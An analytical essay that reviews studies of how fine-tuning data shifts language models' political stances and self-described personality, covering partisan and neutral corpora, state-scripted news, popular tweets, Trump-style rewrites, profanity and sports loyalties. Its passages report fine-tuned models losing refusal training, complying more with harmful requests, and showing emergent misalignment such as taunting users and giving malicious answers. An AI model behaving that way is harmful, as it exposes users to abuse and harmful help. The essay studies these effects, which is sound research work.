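Models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against the three minorities in the table, by roughly 0.5 to 2 points. Feng and colleagues also say that right-leaning models tend to do better on dominant groups such as men and white people. That is true for white people, but the right-leaning Reddit model scored worst of all the models on hate speech against men.

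The right-leaning Reddit model caught 87.4% of the hateful posts about Black people, compared with 84.7% for the left-leaning news model. Its score was lower because it also flagged more harmless posts. Of the posts it flagged, 76.4% were hateful, compared with 82.4% for the news model.

For misinformation, the researchers report that left-leaning models were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, and that right-leaning models did the opposite. For example, both left-leaning models accepted a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, and both right-leaning models accepted a false claim by Trump about crime. The percentages of misinformation flags that were correct only partly fit this pattern. The right-leaning Reddit model did better than the left-leaning one on the New York Times (91.8% against 82.1%), as the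 pattern predicts, but also on Fox News (97.4% against 92.7%). Some of these percentages must come from very few articles. For National Review, the models scored 90.0% or 81.8%, which match nine correct flags out of ten or eleven.

Combining the partisan models raised accuracy at detecting misinformation to 90.9%, from 88.6% for the best single model. The researchers attribute the gain to the variety of perspectives. Combining models often improves accuracy regardless of their politics, so a fairer comparison would have used a combination of models trained on sources from the same side.

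### Neutral text moves the scores too

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, tested whether political text has any special effect on these scores. They used Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3, all instruct models with 4 to 8 billion weights. For each of four tasks, they fine-tuned every model once on a neutral dataset and once on a political one. They put all the data into an instruction format and trained only a small set of added weights.

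They gave each model the questionnaire with ten wordings of the instruction and eight combinations of sampling settings, which control how the model picks words. They discarded incomplete attempts, which left 2,693 questionnaires. The sampling settings made little difference, but the wording of the instruction had a significant effect on the economic scores of all four models. Fine-tuning also moved the scores.

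Surprisingly, the neutral datasets moved scores about as often as the political ones. Each kind of data had 32 chances to cause a significant shift (four models, four tasks and two axes). By the researchers' count, neutral data did so 26 times and political data 24 times. The shifts were also similar in size. On the social axis, the published differences average 0.83 points for neutral data and 1.01 for political data. On the economic axis, they average 1.26 and 1.24. Summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.28 points, while summaries of political news moved it by 2.36. The researchers found the same general pattern with 8 Values, another political questionnaire.

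When Kamal and colleagues compared the neutral and political versions of a model directly, the scores differed significantly in 25 of the 30 comparisons they published. Their conclusion that the political content of the training data makes no difference to the outcome therefore goes too far. They based it on how often each kind of data moved a score away from its starting point, but two datasets can move a score equally often and equally far in opposite directions.

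Llama's individual answers show the direction of the changes most clearly. One annotator labeled the answers to each question as left or right, and the table gives the share of changed answers that moved left.

| Task | Neutral data | Moved left | Political data | Moved left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | 65% | News articles | 46% |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | 47% | Political question sessions | 73% |
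| Conversation | General conversations | 28% | Voters' political chats with language models | 74% |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | 62% | Political news | 55% |

All of the significance tests call for some caution. The 80 questionnaires for each model come from a single training run, and about eight in ten are near-repeats because the sampling settings hardly affect the answers. Treating the questionnaires as independent makes small differences look more certain than they are. The researchers trained three copies with different random seeds on the scientific summaries, but they compared the quality of the copies' summaries, not their politics.

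### Taking a side and discussing politics

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they compared different things. Feng and colleagues compared left-leaning text with right-leaning text, while Kamal and colleagues compared political text with text about other subjects. Most of the political datasets in the later study weren't chosen to represent one side. The news dataset, for instance, mixes articles labelled left, right and centre. If left-leaning and right-leaning articles shift a model in opposite directions, a mixture could easily have no more effect than film reviews.

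The political chats are the exception. They come from conversations in which voters' support for the right fell noticeably, so the text probably leans left. Llama moved left after training on them and right after training on general conversations, as expected if a corpus's lean matters. But this is weak evidence, because Falcon moved left after training on either set, with 75% and 73% of its changed answers shifting that way.

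In the 2023 results, a shift from the starting score is poor evidence on its own, because the average economic changes that Feng and colleagues reported are smaller than the average change from neutral data in the later study. Their better evidence is that left and right corpora generally moved models in opposite directions, across two models and two kinds of source. A single pair of opposite shifts would be weak evidence, because neutral datasets can produce one too, as film reviews and general conversations did in Llama.

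Model size is another possible reason for the different results. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, found that larger models lean further towards left-wing parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting questionnaire, so political findings from a 125-million-weight model may not carry over to a big one. Kamal and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on a 1-billion-weight Llama and got broadly the same results, which suggests that the effect of neutral text isn't peculiar to one size. But the training method changed along with the size. Feng and colleagues trained base models on running text, and Kamal and colleagues trained instruct models on requests and answers. (Even those weren't pairs written to argue for a stance, which is a more direct way to change a model's opinions.)

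### Are political questionnaires worth using?

The main argument for questionnaires is that they require less computation than free-text answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) used the Political Compass Test to collect millions of answers, and collecting free-text answers on that scale would have taken too much computation. Different questionnaires also tend to give similar results. *POW* (2025) describes earlier work in which 14 of 15 political tests placed ChatGPT on the left, and a later expansion of that work in which 23 of 24 models scored left of centre.

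That agreement is good evidence about the general lean of chatbots. It's much weaker evidence that a one-point change after fine-tuning is meaningful, because changing the instruction can also move the score. Debevc and colleagues found that asking a model to reason in free text before choosing an option systematically changed its position. *Templated or fully synthetic?* adds that a model may recognise a question as a test item and answer it differently. Its alternative is to give models open-ended requests that closely imitate those in real chat logs.

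A model's position on the compass may also be a poor predictor of what it does. Debevc and colleagues had models detect hate speech while playing various political roles. The roles affected detection less than the size of the model and the group under attack did. This fits the 2023 results, where even models six points apart on the social axis differed by only a point or two in detection.

Kamal and colleagues treat the effect of neutral text as a reason to doubt the questionnaires, since reading mathematical formulas wouldn't change a person's politics. But neutral text might really change a model's politics. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that reward models, which score other models' answers during training, favoured left-leaning positions after training on datasets of everyday and scientific facts. So some of the shifts that look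 like measurement error could be real, and we can't tell which from a questionnaire alone.

### State-scripted news and a larger model

The closest later test on a larger model used Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which has about a hundred times as many weights as the RoBERTa model tested in 2023. They used three kinds of Chinese-language text: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random web pages. They then gave each model the same standard English-language assistant training.

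In *State media control influences large language models*, the researchers asked open questions about China's leaders and institutions instead of using a questionnaire, and checked whether the answers were more favourable than the base model's. According to a published summary of the paper, GPT-4o judged the answers and the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, compared with about half expected if the training had no effect. Topic-matched news and random web pages also made answers more favourable, but less so. This one experiment therefore shows both earlier findings, that text not selected for slant shifts the model's answers and that slanted text shifts them further. The gap between the scripted articles and the topic-matched news is the best estimate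 of what the slant added. The random web pages are a less clean control, since Chinese web pages may well be more favourable to the Chinese government than the mostly English text Llama 2 was first trained on.

Text of this kind is already common in training data. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large open training dataset, matched state-coordinated articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extends the search for state media in training data to 114 languages.

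The experiment doesn't test leakage, because the questions were about the same government that the articles praised. A model that learned to praise China's leaders might have kept its old views on abortion or taxes. The Political Compass Test includes propositions that partisan news seldom covers, such as whether astrology explains things accurately or whether abstract art counts as art. Comparing the 2023 models' answers to each of those items would test leakage better than comparing their total scores.

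## Popular short tweets: the "brain rot" experiment

Unlike partisan news and state-scripted articles, a large collection of tweets doesn't push a side unless someone selects them for their politics. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, selected tweets that were short and popular, or sensational and shallow, and found that further training on them changed how models describe their own personalities. Fortune (2025) reported that such posts bring out a model's darkest traits.

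That coverage was of the paper's first version, from October 2025. The latest version, which adds the subtitle "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X", has different figures for the control tweets and more cautious claims. The first version called data quality "a causal driver" of the decline, while the latest says that social effects of data "could be" one. The scores below are from the latest version unless noted otherwise. They show a steep rise in psychopathy in only one of four models.

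### Two definitions of junk

"Brain rot" is slang for what endless trivial content supposedly does to people's minds. Xing and colleagues define junk as content that gets the most engagement in a trivial way, and they turned this definition into two rules for selecting tweets.

The first rule, M1, sorts tweets by length and popularity and ignores their content. Junk tweets have fewer than 30 tokens and a popularity above 500, counting likes, retweets, replies and quotes together. About half the tweets in the collection are that short, but only about 3% are that popular. Control tweets have a popularity of zero and more than 100 tokens, which puts them among the longest 1%. M1 therefore compares two extremes rather than ordinary tweets.

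The second rule, M2, classifies tweets by content. GPT-4o-mini labelled each tweet as junk or high-quality. Junk included conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait, spam and posts showing off a perfect holiday or relationship. High-quality tweets had to be accurate, educational or thoughtful. Three graduate students labelled a sample by the same standard, and their labels matched the model's 76% of the time.

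The tweets date from 2021 to 2023, so they don't include anything that went viral later. The researchers also dropped any tweet containing characters outside ASCII, a basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. This removed every tweet with an emoji, so the remaining tweets probably lack much of the typical look of popular tweets.

The experiment then had three steps:

1. For each rule, the researchers mixed junk and control tweets in five proportions, from no junk to all junk, keeping the amount of text about the same. The supply of M1 control tweets set the limit, at 1.22 million tokens.
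2. They continued the pretraining of four instruct models on each mixture. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 in two sizes (7 billion and 0.5 billion weights) and Qwen 3 4B, a model that reasons at length before answering.
3. They repeated instruction tuning on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of requests and answers. The starting models got the same tuning, to keep the comparison fair.

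Because of the third step, the finished models are assistants again, unlike GPT-4chan and Yotsuba. If a trait remains after training on 5,000 polite requests and answers, it is harder to dismiss as imitation of the earlier training text.

### The personality scores

The researchers used TRAIT, a multiple-choice questionnaire that measures how a model describes itself rather than how it treats people. Three of its eight scales cover the "dark" traits of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (roughly callousness, self-importance and manipulativeness). Scores run from 0 to 100. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

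| Training text | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Machiavellianism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets | 2.2 | 33.5 | 17.8 | 75.6 |
| M1 (short and popular), 0% junk | 39.7 | 21.9 | 23.7 | 75.3 |
| M1, 20% junk | 39.3 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 75.0 |
| M1, 50% junk | 29.4 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 68.0 |
| M1, 80% junk | 74.1 | 28.3 | 35.4 | 66.8 |
| M1, 100% junk | 75.7 | 47.0 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| M2 (sensational or shallow), 0% junk | 25.8 | 24.2 | 28.5 | 70.6 |
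| M2, 20% junk | 27.3 | 23.7 | 33.1 | 71.6 |
| M2, 50% junk | 23.5 | 16.9 | 20.2 | 69.9 |
| M2, 80% junk | 9.3 | 17.4 | 22.7 | 74.2 |
| M2, 100% junk | 46.1 | 20.9 | 26.1 | 82.0 |

The most dramatic result in the paper is the rise in the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on junk, meaning popular short tweets. Training on the control set, long tweets that nobody liked or shared, raised the score to 39.7. The junk therefore accounts for 36.0 points, about half of the total rise, and the other half came from training on tweets of some kind.

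The long, unpopular control tweets lowered the narcissism score from 33.5 to 21.9, while the junk tweets raised it to 47.0, so a comparison with the starting model alone would understate the effect of the junk. Openness, which isn't in the table, rose from 52.5 to 70.1 after training on junk and to 69.9 after training on the control tweets. The junk evidently didn't cause this increase, although the paper counts it among the positive effects of junk.

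The junk-trained model was probably not answering at random, because its conscientiousness score stayed at about 89 while its psychopathy score rose sharply. A model that could no longer understand the questions would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

The results for mixtures of junk and control tweets are harder to interpret. Under M1, agreeableness falls steadily as the share of junk rises. Psychopathy falls at first, then jumps by 45 points as the share rises from 50% to 80%. Replacing 20% of the control tweets with junk changed each of the eight traits by less than one point, which is surprising given how much the scores vary elsewhere in the table.

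The project's website, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, still shows the figures from the paper's first version. Only the M1 control and mixture scores have changed since then, while the pure-junk scores are identical, so the researchers evidently changed the control tweets or retrained those models. The half-junk mixture's psychopathy score fell from 57.2 to 29.4. A single mixture's score can apparently change by tens of points for reasons unrelated to its share of junk, and the smooth "dose response" that the paper describes does not fit the psychopathy results.

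Under M2 there is even less of a pattern. Training on pure junk gave a psychopathy score of 46.1, but a mix with one-fifth high-quality tweets gave 9.3, well below the 25.8 for high-quality tweets alone. Narcissism and Machiavellianism were slightly lower after pure junk than after high-quality tweets alone, and agreeableness was more than eleven points higher.

### One model out of four

The other three models changed much less. This table gives the score after M1 junk minus the score after the M1 control tweets.

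| Model | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Machiavellianism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +36.0 | +25.1 | +9.3 | −11.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −2.3 | −2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | +7.8 | +10.1 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +1.3 | +7.9 | +8.1 | −2.6 |

Psychopathy scores rose by an average of 11.5 points across the four models, but by 3.3 without Llama. Qwen 2.5 7B, which is nearly the same size as Llama, scored 1.1 out of 100 for psychopathy after training on pure junk. Someone who tested only Qwen would have concluded that popular tweets don't affect personality.

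Xing and colleagues summarise the four models with Hedges' g, which divides the average difference by the spread between models and shrinks the result to allow for a small sample:

g = (1 − 3 / (4 × 6 − 1)) × (mean after junk − mean after control) / pooled standard deviation

The 6 is the number of scores (eight) minus the number of groups (two). For psychopathy, the means are 22.8 and 11.3 and the pooled standard deviation is 28.6, so g is about 0.35, just above the researchers' 0.3 threshold for a more than trivial effect. Llama's score raises both the average difference and the spread, so a 36-point change in one model results in a small overall effect.

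Agreeableness changed less than psychopathy in Llama but more consistently across the four models. It fell in all four after training on short, popular tweets (g of about −0.62). After training on sensational or shallow tweets, it rose in all four, by 1.6 to 11.4 points compared with training on high-quality tweets. Four models are too few to be confident of either result, but the consistent direction makes the agreeableness effect more likely to be real than the psychopathy effect, which got more attention.

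### What the tweets might have taught

Both kinds of junk are far less hostile than /pol/. The researchers measured toxicity with a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1. M1 junk averaged 0.052 and its control tweets averaged 0.031. For M2, the averages were 0.054 and 0.017. Insults, anger and words such as "I" and "me" were also more common in both kinds of junk than in their control tweets.

The researchers suggest that these differences may help explain the darker scores under M1, but they don't claim to have shown it. The M2 results weaken this explanation. M2 junk was about as toxic as M1 junk, with a wider gap from its control, yet it made the models more agreeable and Llama slightly less narcissistic.

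Negative sentiment fits the changes in agreeableness better. M1 junk was more negative than its control tweets (0.175 against 0.058), and models trained on it became less agreeable. M2 junk was less negative than its control tweets (0.199 against 0.254), and models trained on it became more agreeable. The M2 difference arose mainly because the control tweets included long, gloomy political commentary. The models may therefore have picked up a generally negative or positive tone rather than malice, but two comparisons can't establish that, because the sets also differ in many other ways, including subject matter.

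The M1 scores also don't separate the effect of length from that of popularity. Junk tweets were both shorter and more popular than control tweets, so either property could have changed Llama's self-description. Xing and colleagues trained separate models on tweets selected only by length or only by popularity, but they published no personality results for those models, only results for reasoning, long texts and safety.

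### Harmful requests

The safety tests come closer to observing behavior, since they check whether a model follows harmful instructions. The researchers used AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and a part of HH-RLHF made up of people's attempts to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. Higher risk scores are worse.

In all four models, both risk scores were 1 to 21 points higher after training on M1 junk than after training on the control tweets. This pattern is more consistent than most of the personality results. The researchers also trained copies of Llama on random tweets and on C4, a large collection of ordinary web pages, using the same amount of text and the same procedure.

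| Llama 3 8B trained on | AdvBench risk | HH-RLHF risk | RULER (long texts) | ARC-Challenge with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further text | 61.4 | 57.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 |
| Long, unpopular tweets | 68.0 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 72.1 |
| Web pages (C4) | 75.2 | 62.8 | 90.3 | 66.6 |
| Random tweets | 83.1 | 67.8 | 76.4 | 66.8 |
| Short, popular tweets | 88.8 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 57.2 |

The random tweets are probably the most informative control in the paper. Fewer than 3% of tweets in the collection are popular by the M1 standard, so a random sample contains very little viral content. Random tweets still raised the AdvBench risk by 21.7 points, compared with 27.4 for pure junk, and caused about three-quarters as much loss on long texts. Most of the damage on those two tests seems to come from training on tweets at all, and the popular ones add a bit more. The researchers published no personality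 scores for random tweets or web pages, so it's hard to tell whether viral tweets affect Llama's psychopathy score much more than ordinary tweets would.

Tweet length affected AdvBench risk far more than popularity did. Tweets selected only for being short raised the risk by 28.6 points compared with long ones, while tweets selected only for being popular raised it by 6.4 points compared with unpopular ones. Popularity mattered more on the reasoning test, where it lowered the score by 16.6 points and shortness lowered it by 10. The paper's summary calls popularity the better indicator of brain rot, which fits the reasoning result but not the AdvBench one.

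The share of junk doesn't predict the risk neatly either. In the first version, Llama's HH-RLHF risk under M1 was 62.8 with no junk, 45.8 with half junk and 70.8 with pure junk. The half-junk model was safer on this test than the starting model. In the latest version the dip almost disappears, with scores of 63.4, 61.6, 68.0, 70.6 and 70.8 as the share of junk rises from none to all. Under M2, high-quality tweets alone raised the AdvBench risk from 61.4 to 83.8, and pure junk raised it only slightly more, to 84.4.

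A loss of refusal training explains the model's higher risk score more simply than a change to a malicious personality does. Earlier research cited by Xing and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse. The starting Llama's score was already high, at 61.4, perhaps partly because of the extra Alpaca tuning. The model also complied more often, which would be odd for a less agreeable character. Hostile or self-important replies to ordinary requests would be better evidence of a new persona, but the researchers didn't test for those.

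### The habit of answering briefly

The shortness of the tweets did clearly show up in the models' behaviour. The researchers asked Llama to write out its reasoning before answering school science questions from the ARC-Challenge set. Accuracy fell from 72.1% after training on the control tweets to 57.2% after training on pure M1 junk (the paper's first version gave 74.9% for the control). In about three-quarters of its wrong answers, the junk-trained model had skipped the reasoning altogether.

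Training on short tweets had a smaller effect when they weren't also selected for popularity. A model trained on tweets chosen only for being short got 402 of the 1,172 questions wrong, and it skipped the reasoning in 30% of those wrong answers. The model trained on short and popular tweets got 501 wrong and skipped the reasoning in 75% of them. GPT-4o-mini sorted the errors, so the exact percentages depend on how it classified them.

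Here the model picks up the style of the tweets rather than an opinion. Tweets rarely work through a problem step by step, and a model trained on them stops doing so in science questions, even after training on 5,000 examples of how an assistant answers. This change is also much easier to link to the training text than a rise in psychopathy is.

Reasoning also declined in a larger model, Llama 3 70B, which lost 5 points on ARC-Challenge after training on M1 junk. For this model, the researchers published only a comparison with the starting model, so some of the loss may come from training on any text. They didn't publish personality scores for it.

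### How much of the damage was reversible?

The 5,000 Alpaca examples that every model received had already repaired some of the damage. After pure M1 junk, Llama scored 30 on RULER, the test of long texts, without these examples and 72 with them. Much of the initial damage was therefore a loss of the ability to follow instructions, and a small amount of instruction data restored much of that ability.

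Xing and colleagues then tried to reverse the remaining decline in the junk-trained Llama. They increased the Alpaca data from 5,000 examples to about 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Separately, they continued pretraining the model on up to 1.2 million tokens of control tweets, then instruction-tuned it. Adding instruction data worked better than adding control tweets, but neither returned the model to its starting level. The best results were still 17.3 points short on ARC-Challenge, 9 points short on RULER and 17.4 points worse on AdvBench.

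Measured against the scores in the table above, training on Alpaca reverses about 60% of the loss on long texts and a bit over a third of the rise in AdvBench risk, but only about an eighth of the loss in reasoning. The researchers conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. That may be right, but Alpaca's mostly short answers may instead be poor material for teaching a model to reason at length again. A set of worked solutions would have been a fairer test.

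They also tried to repair the reasoning without training, by showing the model a critique of its answer and asking it to answer again. When the model wrote its own critique, it made even more errors. Critiques from GPT-4o-mini brought the rate of skipped reasoning back to about the starting level after six rounds, though some of that improvement may have come from reasoning that GPT-4o-mini supplied.

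Training with a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) prevented much of the damage. At one-tenth of the usual rate, Llama scored 87.6 on RULER after training on pure junk, instead of 71.0. But it also learned less from the tweets, which is a drawback for a developer who wants a model to learn a corpus well. Its average loss on the training text fell from 4.57 to 3.03, compared with 2.20 at a learning rate a hundred times higher. This means the typical probability it gave the correct next token rose from about 1% to 5%, instead of 11%.

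The researchers did not test how any of these repairs affected personality. The published results cover only reasoning, long texts and harmful instructions, so it is unknown whether ten times as much instruction data would lower Llama's psychopathy score. The model that scored 75.7 had already been trained on the 5,000 examples, so a modest amount of assistant training is evidently not enough to remove the change. The researchers could find out more by giving the questionnaire to the repaired models they have already trained.

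## Trump-style prose and sports loyalties: shifts without political content

The brain-rot experiment couldn't separate the effect of the tweets' subject matter from the effect of their style. Changing only the wording of a text while keeping its content tests style more cleanly. One experimenter trained a model on an old essay on evolution, rewritten in the style of Donald Trump's tweets, and the model became more authoritarian. A later study used training text that gave only the name of a favourite sports team. Those models' political answers also changed, but not in the predicted direction.

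### Wallace rewritten as Trump

The first experiment comes from a post on the forum LessWrong by a summer research fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit that studies how advanced AI could cause large-scale suffering. The fellow used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 848 excerpts of *Evolution*, an essay by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, in the style of Trump's tweets. This produced three datasets: the original excerpts, the Trump-style versions, and a half-and-half mixture of the two.

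The fellow fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each dataset, then gave the Political Compass Test ten times to each of the three new models and to the unchanged GPT-4.1. The model trained on the Trump-style text scored significantly more authoritarian. The model trained on the mixture shifted in the same direction, but less. The fellow also cites the models' written explanations of their answers as evidence of the shift.

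Also training a model on the original excerpts makes this a better test than most. Kamal and colleagues found that neutral text alone can move a compass score, but the two versions of the essay share their subject and most of their claims. A gap between the two models must therefore come from the rewriting or from chance differences between training runs, and repeating the questionnaire can't rule out those chance differences.

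The mixture may have produced a smaller shift because the model became mildly authoritarian across all questions, or because it adopted the Trump persona on some questions and answered the rest as before. Checking the individual answers would distinguish these. Either way, some shift remained when half of the training text was Wallace's own sober prose, which matters in practice because most real corpora contain many voices.

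### Was the rewritten text neutral?

To check the rewrites for political bias, the fellow had GPT-4o-mini label each on a five-step scale from very left-wing to very right-wing. It labelled almost all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. So the fine-tuned model probably didn't learn its new answers from right-wing opinions in the text.

But the labels run from left to right, and the reported shift was on the authoritarian axis. A passage can be neutral about taxes and still praise strength and express contempt for weakness, which is a particular risk when the subject is evolution. To invent an example, a Trump-style sentence on natural selection might read "The strong WIN, the weak are GONE, and that's nature, folks!" A rater could fairly call that neutral between left and right, even though it is close to an authoritarian outlook. It would be better to ask the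 rater how authoritarian each passage sounds, or to repeat the experiment with an essay about tides instead of evolution.

GPT-4o-mini also rewrote and rated the text, so it may have missed any slant it introduced. It may also have passed traits to GPT-4.1 through subliminal learning, in which a model sometimes picks up another model's traits from text that shows no sign of them. The effect seems to require closely related models, which these two may be, since both come from OpenAI. Training an unrelated model, such as Qwen, on the same rewrites would help rule this out.

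### Trump, or just the shouting?

The fellow thinks GPT-4.1 generalized from purely stylistic features to a more authoritarian persona. This is plausible, since the model was presumably trained on many of Trump's tweets and a lot of writing about his politics. Weaker links between style and ideology exist in ordinary writing. *Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs* cites research that found more noun-based constructions in conservative language, and other studies that inferred people's ideology from their non-political social media posts. A model trained to predict text could learn such links without anyone pointing them out.

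However, the experiment tested only one rewritten style. Capital letters, boasts and short verdicts might make a model sound more forceful, and choose more forceful answers, whoever the author appears to be. Rewriting Wallace in the voice of a boxing announcer would test this. If that moved GPT-4.1 as much, Trump's politics would explain little of the shift. A blunt politician with libertarian views would be a better comparison, because the writing style and the author's politics would then predict shifts in opposite directions.

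The fellow suggests that the same process could help explain why chatbots tend to express left-wing views. Developers reward assistants for writing in a certain style, and models may associate that style with people on the left. This experiment supports the idea only indirectly, because the shift it found was towards authoritarianism. Developers also train models directly on how to handle contentious subjects, which could affect their politics regardless of style.

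### Encyclopedia answers with swearing

Another LessWrong report, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, tested whether swearing, a style that doesn't belong to anyone in particular, could cause emergent misalignment by itself. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data, such as code with security holes.

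The training data began as plain answers to requests for information about random Wikipedia topics. A language model rewrote them to include frequent swearing but kept the facts the same. Two models then screened the results and rejected any with other problems, such as hostility to the reader or insulting remarks about ethnic groups, which left about 2,000. The experimenter trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these and another on the plain answers, then asked both copies the questions from the original research on emergent misalignment.

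The sweary model taunted a user who said they were bored, and it called another a "son of a bitch". The experimenter had tried to screen rudeness to readers out of the training text, so this rudeness to users is better evidence of leakage than anything from the 4chan models.

An LLM judge greatly exaggerated how harmful the answers were. It rated them from 0 to 100 for how well they matched human values. The experimenter told it to disregard profanity, but it still gave zero to the reply to the bored user, which did little more than ask, very crudely, what the boredom was about. The experimenter then read the 75 lowest-rated answers and found ten clearly malicious and two merely selfish. The other 63 were mostly coarse, odd or incoherent. The copy trained on clean answers gave no malicious ones, so training on profane answers did have some harmful effect.

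The experimenter concludes that all the answers fit the type of person who swears a lot. Released models also gave some misaligned answers when prompted to swear, without any fine-tuning, so the association between swearing and bad behaviour was evidently in the models already.

Some of the answers were political. When asked about ruling the world, the sweary model often proposed far-left policies, such as a global minimum wage, extreme redistribution of wealth and a near-total ban on fossil fuels. If blunt language always pushed a model towards Trump's politics, these answers would be surprising, so they slightly favour the idea that the particular voice matters. The evidence is thin, because this experiment used a different model and no political questionnaire. (A world ruler who imposes a minimum wage on everyone isn't much of a libertarian either.)

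A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning only taught the model to start swearing, and the rest of each answer followed from the first swear word. To test this, the experimenter plans to have the original Llama continue the sweary model's answers from that word. If its continuations are just as rude, fine-tuning changed how the model opens its answers more than it changed the model's character. GPT-4.1's political answers could likewise follow from its wording, which researchers could check by making the model choose an option before writing any prose.

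*megasilverfist's shortform* describes another planned test, which would first teach a model an artificial taboo, such as never discussing certain colours, and then fine-tune it on profanity. If the model then talked freely about the forbidden colours, it would have learned to break rules in general, not just to talk like a foul-mouthed person.

### Can a favourite team reveal someone's politics?

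A favourite team gives a model much less information about a person than a distinctive writing voice does, but an experiment on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, suggested that it might be enough to affect the model's responses. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) began each conversation with a short introduction from an imaginary user and then made a request that the model sometimes refused.

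GPT-3.5 refused 76% of right-leaning requests from users who described themselves as liberal, and 44% from conservatives. For left-leaning requests, it refused 40% from liberals and 68% from conservatives. The researchers used these patterns to measure how conservative the model took other users to be:

conservatism = average of [correlation with refusals to conservatives − correlation with refusals to liberals]

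Fans scored high if ChatGPT refused the same requests from them as from conservatives. Across National Football League teams, this score correlated at 0.42 with how Republican each team's real fans were (p = 0.02). ChatGPT also wrote the fans' introductions, which could include other political clues, such as growing up in the Midwest. The correlation may therefore overstate how much the model inferred from the team alone.

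In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) gave the sports loyalty to the model instead of the user. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to prefer teams from the American South and another to prefer teams from coastal states. Every example paired the question "What's your favorite sports team?" with a team name as the answer. The Southern set had 99 examples and the coastal set 98. College teams appeared once for each sport, so Clemson football, basketball and baseball were three examples.

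Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Nine questions, fixed before the experiment, asked each model for a number from 0 to 9. Eight asked how much it supported:

- gay marriage
- ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency
- abortion
- the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms
- immigration
- spending taxpayers' money on social welfare
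- the Democratic Party
- the Republican Party

The ninth was about how big a problem climate change is. Terry recorded the probabilities of each model's five most likely answers instead of a single reply, which shows how concentrated a model's probability is on one number.

The original Qwen gave one number a probability above 95% on eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread their probability over more numbers, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved several points. The two models' answers were similar to each other and showed no clear liberal or conservative shift. Both sets of answers supported the Second Amendment more than the original's did, and they also supported abortion.

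Some of the more extreme answers contradicted the hypothesis. Terry noted that only the coastal model gave 0 for abortion, and only the Southern model gave 9 for social welfare and 7 for the Democratic Party. These were possible answers rather than each model's usual one, so they don't show that the effect was reversed.

The region therefore had a small effect at most. Terry suggests that the change the two models shared came instead from learning to express opinions at all. The original Qwen usually answers that it has none, whereas every training example contains a question about a preference and an answer that states one. Training a third copy to name its favourite colours or vegetables would test this.

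Part of the shared change may just be a loss of certainty. Suppose that fine-tuning takes a share *u* of a model's probability and spreads it evenly over the ten possible answers:

new average = (1 − u) × old answer + u × 4.5

With u = 0.3, an answer of 9 falls to an average of 7.65, while an answer of 5 falls only to 4.85. The original Qwen usually answered 9 on gay marriage, so added randomness would look like a conservative shift on that question in both models. It usually answered 5 on support for the Republican Party, so the average there would barely change. Mild randomness can't account for centres that moved several points, but it could explain some of the smaller shifts.

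### Asking for reasons

Terry also asked the models to explain their more extreme answers, with each numerical answer already in the conversation. Terry collected 50 explanations for each selected answer and had the original Qwen sort them into five types.

The Southern model's explanations for a score of 1 on gay marriage included three of these types. One justified the score by saying, "The choice of 1 was to show that I do not support gay marriage". Another said the score should have been 9. A third called marriage equality a basic human right, which contradicts the score. Other explanations did not address the question or made no sense. When asked why it had given abortion a 9, the coastal model once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection."

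The coastal model was incoherent more often than the Southern one, and even its coherent answers came with justifications less often. Both models also had trouble explaining ordinary answers, such as 9 for gay marriage, so the confusion wasn't limited to extreme views. The original Qwen nearly always explained such answers. Training for four passes on about a hundred nearly identical examples seems to have damaged the models' general ability to explain themselves.

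A model with a settled new political persona would probably defend its views more consistently than this. But Terry supplied the number, which makes consistency difficult. The model may have assigned that number a low probability, in which case retracting it is reasonable.

### Why the regional cue may have failed

One reason may be that the team data looks more like a list of teams in a region than the loyalties of someone who lives there. A real fan usually has one favourite team, or a few, but the Southern model learned to give 99 different answers to the same question, including bitter rivals. The Trump-style excerpts, in contrast, all sound like the same man. Training a model to support a single team, and to talk about it as a fan would, might produce more of the expected political shift.

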